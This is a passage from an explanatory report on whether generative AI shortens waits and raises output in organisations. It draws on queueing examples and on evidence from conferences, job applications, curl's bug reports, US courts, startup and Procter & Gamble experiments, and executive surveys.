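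If the analyst fills the saved time with extra requests, 7% more work gets done, but everyone waits as long as before. Two colleagues benefit, because the analyst would otherwise have turned down their requests. If a team has a fixed backlog, the extra output shortens the queue, as it did in the claims office after the storm.

More care lengthens the wait slightly unless it prevents rework. Preventing just one repeat request a week brings the wait well below its starting level. But if AI saves the analyst two hours and adds three hours of checking and correcting, the wait rises to 9.3 hours, because at 90% utilisation the analyst had little time to spare.

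The 85% of Danish users who moved on to other tasks could belong in several of these rows. The survey had no question about whether anyone was waiting for those tasks, which determines whether a colleague or customer noticed the saving.

Workers don't always get to choose how to use the time they save. Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026), in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, interviewed 14 system administrators and other IT professionals who used generative AI daily. Several said that their organisations had come to treat AI-assisted speed as normal. One recalled delivery times for some projects falling from two months to two weeks. Participants also described repeatedly writing prompts, testing scripts and correcting output, work that managers didn't count when judging their productivity. Teams that weren't allowed to use AI for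 security reasons looked slow by comparison. Interviews with 14 people who all used the tools can show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are.

### When the reader does the work

A worker can also save time by passing work on to someone else. If the worker sends a colleague a polished AI-written report that leaves out figures the colleague needs, the colleague has to find them or ask for them and wait. The worker saves time, but the report takes longer to become useful.

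The most quoted figure on this comes from a 2025 survey by the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford, published in *Harvard Business Review*. They asked 1,150 American desk workers about "workslop", their name for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. About 40% said they had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with.

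This is weak evidence for the size of the problem. Recipients had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and nobody timed how long they spent on it. The survey also didn't compare this work with the poor reports people wrote before AI. BetterUp sells training and coaching to employers, so it benefits if they worry about how their staff use AI.

The Danish survey gives better evidence that AI creates work for other people, though it doesn't measure how much. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had created more work for 4% of workers who had never used one. Among teachers who had never used one, the share was 10%, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI. These shares are more trustworthy than BetterUp's 40% because the sample resembles the workforce in these occupations. But the students were using AI on homework, so the teachers' result is weak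 evidence about reports between colleagues.

Longer text may burden readers even when it is good. Physicians' replies at UC San Diego and code changes at the company that He and colleagues studied were longer with AI, but neither study measured how much time or effort patients or colleagues spend reading ordinary text.

A small share of bad documents can cancel the time saved on many good ones. If AI saves a writer 20 minutes on each report, and each bad report wastes two hours of its reader's time, the firm loses time overall once more than one report in six is bad. The writer would still record 20 minutes saved on every report.

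## When cheaper requests bring more work

People outside an organisation use the same AI tools as its staff. A job application, a court complaint or a bug report that once took an evening to write can now take minutes. Even if staff handle each request faster, they can end up with more work than before if people send more requests.

### The break-even point

A team's workload is the number of requests multiplied by the working time each one takes. Suppose a team gets 100 requests a week and spends an hour on each. AI then cuts the task time by 15%, to 51 minutes, so the same requests take 85 hours. If the number of requests grows to 118 a week, the team is back at 100 hours. The general rule is

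break-even growth = 1 / (1 − share of task time saved) − 1

| Task time saved | Growth in requests that uses up the saving |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 15% | 18% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 67% | 200% |

At the break-even point the average wait is still a little shorter than before, because each request ahead in the queue takes less time. But if a team was already busy 90% of the time and saves 15% of the time on each request, a 31% increase in requests is enough to give it more work than it can ever finish.

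The rule assumes that the new requests resemble the old ones. If they take longer to judge, a smaller increase in requests is enough to cancel the saving. If only the senders have AI, any increase in requests adds to the workload.

### Conference papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where a committee of researchers chooses the papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the 2025 and 2026 conferences received about 800 submissions each. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new limits. STOC listed 1,665 submissions, exceeding that range despite the limits.

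The committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers per member, compared with eight if there had been 800 papers. Reviewers would have to spend 52% less time on each paper to keep their workload the same.

Authors probably won't wait longer for an answer, because STOC set a submission deadline of 2 November 2026 and promised decisions by 1 February 2027. With the review period fixed, extra submissions reduce the attention each paper gets. The committee said it feared that too many papers would make meaningful discussion impossible.

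The committee blames AI tools, which let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. The timing fits that explanation, and submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%. But submission counts alone don't show how many of the papers researchers would have written without AI. STOC requires authors to disclose substantive AI use and makes the papers public, so someone could count the disclosures, though the count would miss authors who hide their use.

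Submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR grew even faster. The STOC committee reports that ICLR had 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR's organisers write that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools were good enough to play a substantive part in it. So the 67% rise from 2025 to 2026 is weaker evidence of AI's effect than the tripling from 2026 to 2027.

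Both conferences responded by capping submissions. STOC allows each author up to five papers, prints the authors' names on them and asks for a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. The video restores some of the effort that AI removed, because an author has to understand the paper well enough to explain it.

ICLR limited each author to 20 papers, a number fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the year before. It also allows each author only one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. Such papers made up about 20% of submissions in 2026. About 40% of them came from people who had submitted several, so the rule would have affected at most 8% of that year's papers. The organisers expected the share to be much higher for 2027. They also admit that the rule gives newcomers a reason to offer a qualified reviewer co-authorship on work the reviewer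 didn't do.

AI may also reduce the work of reviewing. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, argues that it can make reviews faster and better, and STOC lets reviewers use it to support their own judgement. If AI halved the time per paper, the committee's workload would return to roughly its earlier level.

### Job applications

Employ, a recruiting-software company, counted 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 in 2024, according to HR Dive. To review them all in the same total time per job, recruiters would need to spend about 20% less time on each application. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, cites a steeper rise reported by Ashby, another software firm, to roughly 291 applications per hire from about 100 in early 2021.

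It is hard to say how much of this AI caused. Early 2021 was almost two years before ChatGPT came out, and one-click application buttons also make applying easier. Applications per hire also go up when employers hire fewer people. An employer that gets 1,000 applications has 100 per hire if it hires ten people and 200 if it hires five. BambooHR's *More Applicants, Fewer Hires* (2026) found that completed hires had fallen every year since 2022, while the number of applicants had surged since 2021.

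The counts also differ. The 30% rise in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) is measured against the years before the pandemic, whereas LinkedIn reported in 2025 that applications had risen 45% in a single year. Both could be right if the first figure is per job seeker and the second is a total. ICIMS, which also sells recruiting software, found that application volume had dropped by 10% in April 2026 even though openings were at a 12-month peak.

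A cleaner test comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 it gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter to fit the job description. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) had data, hidden from employers, on which of 5.8 million bids used the button. About 65% of the workers with access tried it. They sent more than three-quarters of the letters it wrote within a minute of clicking.

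Yet the number of applications didn't rise much. The economists suggest that the site's caps may explain this, since free members could make six bids a month and members on the cheapest plan with the button could make 100. Before the button, workers whose letters closely matched the job description were more likely to hear back from the employer. Despite the caps, that link weakened by 52% afterwards. It weakened by 36% even among letters that people wrote without the button, so workers who still wrote their own letters benefited less from tailoring them.

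Employers relied more on past reviews instead, and the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and a finished project stayed the same. A school-leaver applying for a first job has no such reviews. The World Economic Forum's *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026) reports that employers are returning to personal referrals.

Evidence on how long hiring takes is mixed. A vice-president at the job site Indeed told Walker that filling a role takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic. But among Employ's customers, it took 63.5 days in 2025, down from 67.7, while applications per job rose by 24%. In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, two-thirds of British employers said AI-generated applications were slowing their hiring. These are opinions, and Robert Half earns money from employers who find hiring difficult.

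AI filters may be keeping hiring times from growing. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reports that they reject the vast majority of applications. Walker cites a survey in which only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. A filter can wrongly reject a good candidate, who then has to keep looking for work, without lengthening the employer's time to fill the job.

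### Security reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. A small team deals with reports of security flaws. From 2019 people could earn money for valid ones, a scheme known as a bug bounty, and it paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project received about two security reports a week in the first half of 2025. About 20% were "AI slop", and only about 5% turned out to be genuine, down from more than 15% in earlier years. The team had to investigate about 20 reports to find one real flaw, compared with fewer than seven before.

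LWN, a free-software news site, describes what Stenberg tried. A form required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans didn't work well because people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Stenberg decided against an entry fee because international payments and refunds would have created more work and the fee would have kept out some people with genuine findings. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

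The number of reports then fell substantially, but a few months later Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. This time most were detailed and good. Halfway through the release cycle, the team already had twelve confirmed flaws to announce, a record for the project.

A good report takes more work than many bad ones because Stenberg has to verify the claim, write a fix, find out when the bug first appeared and write a public advisory. The number of reports grew, and the time each one took probably did too. Users get a safer program, but this work takes time from the rest of the project, and Stenberg apologised for slow replies.

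AI alone can't explain why curl's reports rose so sharply. HackerOne, the platform that handled them, compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the year before curl's bounty ended, reports to those projects stayed flat or fell slightly, although anyone reporting to them had the same AI tools. Stenberg suspects that the money attracted people, but the other projects paid too. The fall in curl's reports after January is also hard to interpret, because curl left HackerOne for GitHub at the same time and returned in March.

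Maintainers also receive unrequested code. Stenberg had heard of projects struggling with poor AI-written pull requests, but as of January 2026 curl had not had that problem.

### Court filings

Courts have less freedom than a conference or a software project to turn people away. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoner petitions. People without a lawyer started an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 6,423 afterwards, a rise of 55%.

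Cases brought by lawyers fell by 3.2%, so the total rose by only 2.9%. If every case took the same amount of work, a 3% saving in court staff's time would cover the increase. Cases without a lawyer may well take more work, because the court has to work out what the person is asking for.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the share of non-prisoner cases in which at least one party had no lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. By fiscal year 2025 there were 41,377 such cases, 62% more than in 2019. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year after it. One would expect growth to accelerate gradually as more people learn to use a new tool, but Cohen-Sasson is clear that the design can't show AI was the cause.

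Cohen-Sasson looked for more direct evidence in the wording of the complaints, testing those in two large categories of case for signs of AI drafting. After subtracting the share flagged in complaints from before ChatGPT, 13.9% of later complaints written freely instead of on a court form showed the signs. The additional cases make up about 35% of the later total. If 13.9% held for all cases, detectable AI drafting could account for at most about two-fifths of the rise, and for less if some of those people would have sued anyway. The test would miss people who only asked a chatbot whether they had a case, or who rewrote its draft.

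Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with signs of AI drafting, compared with 53.6% of the others. An early dismissal limits the work on that case, but someone at the court has to read the complaint first. The filing counts don't show whether other people's cases took longer as a result.

### When self-service takes the easy cases

AI can also keep requests away from staff, as Taobao's chatbot does. Because a chatbot mostly removes easy requests, the number of requests reaching staff falls much more than their workload.

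In a made-up example, a help desk gets 100 requests a day. Sixty are easy and take five minutes each, and forty are hard and take 20, so the staff have 1,100 minutes of work. A chatbot then answers 50 of the easy ones. Staff now get half as many requests, but their work falls by only 23%, to 850 minutes, because the average request takes them 17 minutes instead of 11.

Staff may look slower even when they are working faster. If an AI assistant also cuts the time spent on each remaining request by 15%, the average is still about 14 and a half minutes, almost a third longer than before.

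People in the queue benefit if staffing stays the same. For one worker who was busy 90% of the time, the waiting-time formula gives an average wait of 72 minutes before the chatbot and 22 after it. But if a manager sees half as many requests and halves the staff's hours, there are only 611 minutes a day for 850 minutes of work, and the queue keeps growing. Customers who reach a person have also spent time on a chatbot that couldn't help them, which adds to their lead time.

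This also weakens Commonwealth Bank's case for cutting jobs. If the 2,000 calls a week that its voice bot removed were mostly short questions that took agents 90 seconds each, the bot saved agents about 50 hours a week, little more than one person's working week.

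## Do whole firms produce more?

If AI raises a company's output even after allowing for slower reviews, extra requests and diverted hours, its sales per employee should eventually rise. Company accounts contain almost no information about whether customers wait less, because an insurer that settles the same number of claims sooner has the same revenue.

The results so far give little reason to expect large gains. Danish chatbot users' earnings and hours did not change, and software releases rose much less than the amount of code written. However, one randomised experiment on whole firms found far larger gains.

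### 515 startups with the same tools

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, studied 515 young companies in an online accelerator that the business school INSEAD ran in the autumn of 2025. An accelerator is a short programme that coaches startups and introduces them to investors. The median company had four people. According to Buteau's summary of the paper, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, about half had launched a product and about a third had revenue.

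Every company received about $25,000 in credits for AI models and tools and three hours of technical training a week. The researchers randomly assigned 255 companies to one version of a weekly one-hour workshop and 260 to another. The control group learned general entrepreneurship, such as how to define a customer and test an idea cheaply. The treated group studied companies that had rebuilt their work around AI.

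Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes four of those cases. At FazeShift, which handles companies' unpaid invoices, the usual process had eight steps, with clerks copying figures between a spreadsheet, an accounting program and a bank's website. FazeShift had AI run all eight steps and left only the exceptions to people. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, one product manager could release features that had previously passed from manager to designer to engineer to tester, but also had to start writing tests to check that the AI's versions were better. Ryz Labs built the same prototype three ways at once, and Ranger automated a testing service that its founder had first sold as manual work.

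The table shows the effects. We calculated any control-group figures from the published effects, except for the number of AI uses. The last column gives each outcome's place in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the plan the researchers registered as the programme began.

| Outcome | Control | Effect of the workshops | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different uses of AI | 6.1 | 2.7 more (44%) | Primary |
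| Has paying customers | about 61% | 11 points more (18%) | Part of a primary index |
| Tasks completed | | 12% more | Secondary |
| Revenue | | 1.9 times as much | Secondary |
| Outside capital sought | about $557,000 | $220,000 less (39.5%) | Secondary |
| Demand for labour | | no change | Secondary |

The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts. The additional tasks were internal, such as building the product or a financial model, while the number of customer interviews and investor pitches stayed the same.

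Kim and colleagues say firms face a *mapping problem*, which is finding out where in their production process AI is worth using. Without guidance, people tend to speed up whatever they are already doing. The control firms had the same models and technical training, so a lack of tools can't explain why they did less well. Because both groups had AI, the experiment measures the value of the lessons, and the effect of AI itself could be larger or smaller than 1.9 times.

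The researchers also estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This largely restates the main result, because 26% compounded over 2.7 uses gives about 1.9 times the revenue. The estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by adding uses of AI. If the cases also gave founders better business ideas, the 26% includes the effect of those ideas as well as that of AI.

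### A gain at the top

Revenue and investment gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. Large gains at a few firms can produce a figure like 1.9. Suppose that out of 100 control firms, 50 earn nothing, 40 earn $1,000 each and 10 earn $20,000 each, for a total of $240,000. If the top ten instead earned $41,600 each and the other 90 earned the same as before, the total would be $456,000, or 1.9 times as much.

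The real distribution was less extreme, since the treated group had more firms with customers. But thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post about the paper's charts, reports that 46.6% of treated firms and 48.1% of control firms had any revenue. If those figures are right, the workshops raised some firms' revenue without increasing the share of firms that had any, and the figure for paying customers must include firms that had not yet reported income from them.

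The sums involved are small. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that built an AI system for preparing bids and went from no revenue to $40,000, with four paying customers, in ten weeks. A tenth of the treated group is about 25 companies, so a few such successes can raise the average substantially.

"The top" here means the firms that ended up ahead. Companies with more traction at the start did not gain more, and neither did those with technical founders. One explanation is that AI makes experiments easier to run, so a team can try more ideas and occasionally finds a very good one. That would raise the best results without doing much for the typical firm. It would be hard to tell this from luck in a single ten-week programme, so a second trial would be useful before relying on the size of the effect.

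The founders reported their own revenue, tasks and uses of AI. Two reviewers independently checked each reported use and removed repeats, but a founder who has just spent an hour on AI workflows may be more likely to list them. The figures for labour and capital demand are what founders said they would need. Some of the fall in demand for capital may reflect what founders were taught, since Ranger's case is partly about putting off the search for investors. Nobody measured the quality of the extra work, which matters when a startup has AI draft plans for clinical trials, as one firm did.

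About 70 of the 585 companies enrolled at the start are missing from the analysis, so the 1.6% attrition that Buteau reports must exclude them. The two groups ended up almost equal in size, so the losses probably did not favour either, but that is less reassuring than a true attrition rate of 1.6% would be.

The plan's third primary outcome was whether each company was still operating six months after the programme, but the March paper came out too early to include that. The researchers also did not record how long customers waited. They found higher output, with more tasks and more sales from the same planned staff.

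### Removing a handover

Nordqvist (2026), in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, warns against treating the results as a forecast for established businesses. A team of four can change how it works over a weekend, whereas a large insurer has to agree the change with its legal, IT and claims departments while it keeps paying claims. But the insurer has many more handovers to remove, so its possible gain may be larger, even though it is harder to achieve.

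An experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, suggests how AI might remove one. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, reports on 791 of the company's professionals who spent a working day on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Independent evaluators then judged the proposals.

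People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, researchers and engineers leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones. With AI, both groups wrote more balanced proposals. The model seems to have supplied some of the knowledge a colleague from the other department would have had.

Halving the labour for the same quality would be a large saving, but the effect on lead time could be larger. A chemist might need two hours of a marketing colleague's time for a proposal and wait three days to get it. If AI can cover the marketing questions, the chemist saves the three days as well as the two hours. Mutual Benefit Life's switch to single case managers saved time in much the same way.

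The experiment could not measure such a saving because the pairs worked together on the same day, so nobody had to wait for a partner. It also ended with a proposal, and a new detergent would then need safety tests, a production line and shelf space. Marketing may still insist on approving the idea, which would only move the handover to a later stage.

The gain came mainly from better ideas, and people improved little at choosing among them. A company that gives everyone the tool could therefore leave the same few managers with many more decent proposals to review. The best ideas in the experiment were good enough to enter Procter & Gamble's innovation pipeline, but the researchers did not track them through to launch.

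Other evidence that reorganising matters comes mostly from people who sell AI or advice about it. Anthropic interviewed people at 58 American companies about nearly 300 uses of AI, and AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026) reports that the uses that paid off had required someone to change how the work was organised. Tools that fitted into existing ways of working mostly had not paid off. The main bottleneck was human review of the output. This agrees with the studies of code review, but interviews can't separate the effect of reorganising from the fact that companies reorganise around their most promising projects. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by choosing at random which firms heard about reorganisation.

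Few large organisations have got that far. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* (2026), which summarises research commissioned by an IT company, reports that 89% of organisations use AI and one in four have changed how work is done to benefit from it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of firm-level data, lists a study in which 11% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index had integrated AI deeply into their business processes.

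### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit them in three of the four countries. The executives' earlier forecasts of their firms' sales and staffing had matched later results well, so this panel is better than most business surveys have.

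In the sample, 69% of firms used AI and 41% used language models to write text, but 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on sales per employee over the past three years. Firms without AI could hardly have noticed an effect. If they are all among the 89%, about one in six firms that used AI reported any effect.

The average gain was 0.29%. The researchers calculated this from executives' choices among five answers, counting a small gain (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The average would be about the same if one firm in nine had gained 2.5% and the rest nothing. An executive would have struggled to notice a gain of half a percent or connect it with AI, so "no impact" probably includes some small gains.

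The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected productivity to rise by about 2.3%.

A second survey, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, put more detailed questions to 734 American finance executives at the end of 2025. They estimated how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed sales and employment. The second pair gives an implied productivity gain:

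implied gain in sales per worker = change in sales due to AI − change in employment due to AI

The implied gain averaged 0.6% for 2025, and the executives expected 1.8% for 2026. The gain they reported directly was larger. They said AI had raised output per worker by about 1.7% at firms with fewer than 500 workers and about 2.1% at larger firms. It had raised sales by less, about 0.5% at the smaller firms and 1.0% at the larger ones.

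That gap resembles the one between tasks and releases in software. Baslandze and colleagues think sales will catch up, and point out that the gains reported for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026 in every sector. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, so the match shows only that the executives expect sales to catch up. They may also have overestimated the effect on output, as METR's developers did with their own speed. Or the extra output may be real but not sold, such as unrequested internal reports.

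Firms that invested in AI mainly to develop products or to reach and serve customers had implied productivity growth about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than firms that did not rate those aims as important. Investing to improve production efficiency was not linked to higher growth that year. This fits the startup experiment, where the new uses were mostly in product development. However, the survey can't show that the aims caused the growth.

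The same survey has one of the few firm-level questions related to responsiveness. Executives thought AI had improved the speed and accuracy of decisions by about 2% at smaller firms and 1.6% at larger ones. The question combines speed with accuracy, and the answers are finance chiefs' impressions of decision-making, not records of how long customers waited.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. That is well above the 11% in the four-country survey, but McKinsey's respondents work at organisations that use more AI, and profit is a different measure. A company that cancels a contract with a translation agency raises its profit without raising its output.

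*AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins had stayed flat at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. This is weak evidence against AI, since nobody knows whether revenue per worker would have fallen without it, but it does rule out a gain large enough to show up without a comparison group.

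### The productivity J-curve

One explanation for the small gains so far is that larger ones take time. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve* because measured productivity dips before it rises.

Suppose an insurer with 100 staff settles 20,000 claims a year, or 200 per person. It takes ten people off claims for a year to redesign the process, clean up old data and train their colleagues. The other 90 settle 18,000 claims, so output per employee falls by 10%, to 180. The next year all 100 are back and the new process lets each settle 230. If enough claims arrive, output per employee is 15% above where it started, and the insurer makes up the lost 2,000 claims in eight months.

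The ten people were not idle in the first year. They made something valuable, a better process, but the insurer can't sell it and its accounts record only their wages. Counted properly,

productivity = (claims settled + value of the new process) ÷ staff hours

and much or all of the dip disappears. In this version of the J-curve the dip is mainly a measurement error. In another version, the firm really does work worse for a while, because people make mistakes with the new system and have lost the old routines.

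In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American factories using more AI were less productive. They combined Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses, for 2017 and 2021, with performance data up to 2022. A plant that used considerably more AI than average (one standard deviation) had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined, including labour and equipment.

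When McElheran and colleagues tried to separate cause from correlation, the estimated loss rose to about 44%. That figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had staff with AI skills, and the researchers don't consider it typical. Still, the average effect was negative in most of their analyses.

The factories also built up more work-in-progress inventory, or half-finished goods waiting for the next step. By Little's law, more unfinished goods with no rise in output means each one takes longer to get through the plant. This is an inference, because the researchers did not report lead times and accounts record inventory in dollars, not units. But it is one of the few signs in firm-level data of what happened to waiting times, and it suggests they rose in the early period.

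Older plants did worst. About half of their productivity loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices that had worked before, like those Toyota made famous. This suggests that a firm can damage its existing process while installing a new one.

Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger plants, heavier AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Across firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs. The data don't include the year each plant adopted AI or the point at which the gains outweighed the losses. The growth figures cover only surviving plants, so a plant that adopted AI and then closed counts in the dip but not in the recovery.

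All of this AI predates ChatGPT, and much of it came with new machinery. Installing robots disrupts a factory more than a chat subscription disrupts an office. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, the median large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026 and the median small firm $357, mostly on subscriptions and other running costs. These sums exclude staff time spent on learning and experiments, but they would not pay for a redesign. *When does AI pay off?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of high-tech ventures, found that revenue rose only after a firm had invested enough in AI, and rose more where it had also invested in complementary technology.

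The J-curve may be the wrong explanation for most firms. It predicts later productivity gains for firms that are investing in new processes now. A company that has bought licences but left its work unchanged has made few of those hidden investments, so waiting will not bring it the gains.

### A delay or a limit?

If the gains are only delayed, firms that reorganised early should pull ahead over time. If a stage that AI doesn't speed up limits output, those firms' gains should level off however long they wait. The two predictions look the same for the first year or two, and most firms have used generative AI for only about that long.

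The executive surveys offer an easy test of whether the gains are merely delayed. Baslandze and colleagues' respondents expected a gain of 1.8% for 2026, and Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. If executives again report a gain of about 0.6% for 2026 and now expect the 1.8% in 2027, delay becomes a less convincing explanation. A reported gain near 1.8% would support it, though executives would still be estimating AI's contribution to their own sales.

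A better test would follow individual firms and record when they bought the tools, when they changed the work, and how many hours they spent on the change. The J-curve implies that firms which spent more hours should see a larger initial fall in productivity and a larger gain later, while firms that only bought the tools should see neither. The sample has to include firms that gave up or closed, because leaving them out makes any recovery look better than it was.

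An early adopter's output may jump in its third year because the firm has finished reorganising, or only because it received a much better model that year. Comparing it with a firm that first adopts AI in that same year would help to separate the two explanations. If the newcomer reaches the same output within weeks, the better model explains the jump. If the newcomer's output dips first, as the early adopter's did, the early adopter's new process probably helped.

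A limit on a firm's output should also be visible inside the firm, as work piling up in front of one stage. A software company held back by code review can move more people to review or automate more of it. A limit set by demand is harder to remove. If an office already settles every claim it receives, handling claims faster can only lower its costs or shorten waits. Sales per employee will reflect the lower costs only if the office cuts staff, and it won't reflect the shorter waits.

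## How a study can tell whether an organisation got faster

To find out whether customers wait less, an organisation has to measure how long each request takes from arrival to completion. The usual experiment gives AI to a random half of the workers and compares them with the other half. This works well for task time, but it can't isolate AI's effect on waiting time when both halves serve the same queue, because the time AI frees shortens the wait for everyone.

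### Two agents and one queue

Suppose two support agents, Ana and Ben, take requests from one queue. Requests arrive at random, 10.8 an hour on average, and each takes ten minutes on average, so the agents are busy 90% of the time. Ana then gets an AI tool that cuts her average to eight minutes, while Ben's stays at ten. We calculated the results with a standard queueing model in which the standard deviation of task times equals their mean (c² = 1).

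| Who has AI | Average wait | Ana finishes per hour | Ben finishes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42.6 minutes | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Ana | 15.8 minutes | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Both | 8.6 minutes | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Ana's tool cuts the average wait by 27 minutes. But whoever is free first takes the next request, so Ben's customers gain about as much as Ana's. Hers wait 16.0 minutes on average and his 15.6, so an experimenter who compared the two groups would find no benefit from the tool. Even if AI halved Ana's task time and the average wait fell below four minutes, the two groups' waits would still differ by less than a minute.

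Output per agent misleads in the opposite direction. Ana finishes 22% more requests than Ben, but only by taking requests he would have handled. Together they still finish 10.8 an hour, because that is how many arrive.

Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (2023) includes a simulation of this in a large group of servers, where each new job goes to one of the shortest queues. Doubling the speed of some servers draws work away from the others, so the comparison group changes too.

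Randomising customers instead of workers doesn't solve this problem. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes tests of automated customer support in which the same pool of human operators took over difficult chats from both groups of customers. Both groups therefore met the same seasonal peaks, which makes the comparison fairer in most respects, but they also shared any operator time that the automation freed.

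Alibaba's trial in *Generative AI in Action* had the same limitation. Waits could hardly have changed anyway, because only about 8% of Taobao's official agents had the assistant, and it saved them only seconds per chat.

Time that AI frees on some tasks can also benefit the same worker's other tasks. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 Taobao workers in August 2024, of whom 302 supervised an AI agent that handled some standardised chats. These 302 handled all their other chats themselves, and left those chats less often and for less time than workers without the agent did, so customers whose chats the AI did not handle got more attention. Comparing AI chats with other chats would have missed this gain, but having a separate group of workers without the agent made it possible to detect.

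### Randomising whole teams

A study can give the tool to everyone who serves a queue and compare that queue with others where staff don't have it. An insurer could give the tool to 10 of its 20 claims offices, chosen at random, provided that the offices don't share claims.

A cluster-randomised trial randomises groups, but those groups are not always whole organisations. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports such a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities. The researchers randomised 103 clinicians, not the facilities, so clinicians with and without the language model could be treating patients from the same waiting room. This design suited their main question, whether treatment failed within 14 days (the model made no significant difference), but it would not suit a study of waiting times.

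Randomising offices greatly reduces statistical precision. Suppose each of the 20 offices closes 1,000 claims, and differences between offices account for just 2% of the variation in lead time. Under the standard correction, the 20,000 claims then carry as much information as about 950 unrelated ones. Following 5,000 claims per office would raise that only to about 990, so the insurer needs more offices to improve precision much further. Comparing each office with its own earlier record recovers some of the lost precision.

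A company with a single queue could split it and send each request at random to Ana or Ben. Without AI, this would more than double the average wait, from 43 to 90 minutes, because one agent could sit idle while the other's customers waited. The split would also exaggerate the tool's effect. If only Ana had the tool, her customers would wait 21 minutes and Ben's 90, a difference of 69 minutes, whereas giving both agents the tool in a shared queue would cut the wait by 34 minutes.

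The teams a study compares must also not affect one another. In another simulation from *Causal Message Passing*, people influenced one another, and an ordinary randomised comparison estimated an effect of only 1 when the true effect was 10. Randomising whole clusters of people still gave a biased estimate because about 15% of the links ran between clusters. A study comparing call centre sites would have the same problem if one site sent its overflow calls to another.

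### Switching the tool on and off

An organisation with only one queue can turn the tool on and off for everyone in randomly ordered blocks of time, then compare the blocks. Li, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion*, describe this *switchback* design as one of the most widely used ways to handle congestion in experiments. Ride-hailing and delivery companies use it.

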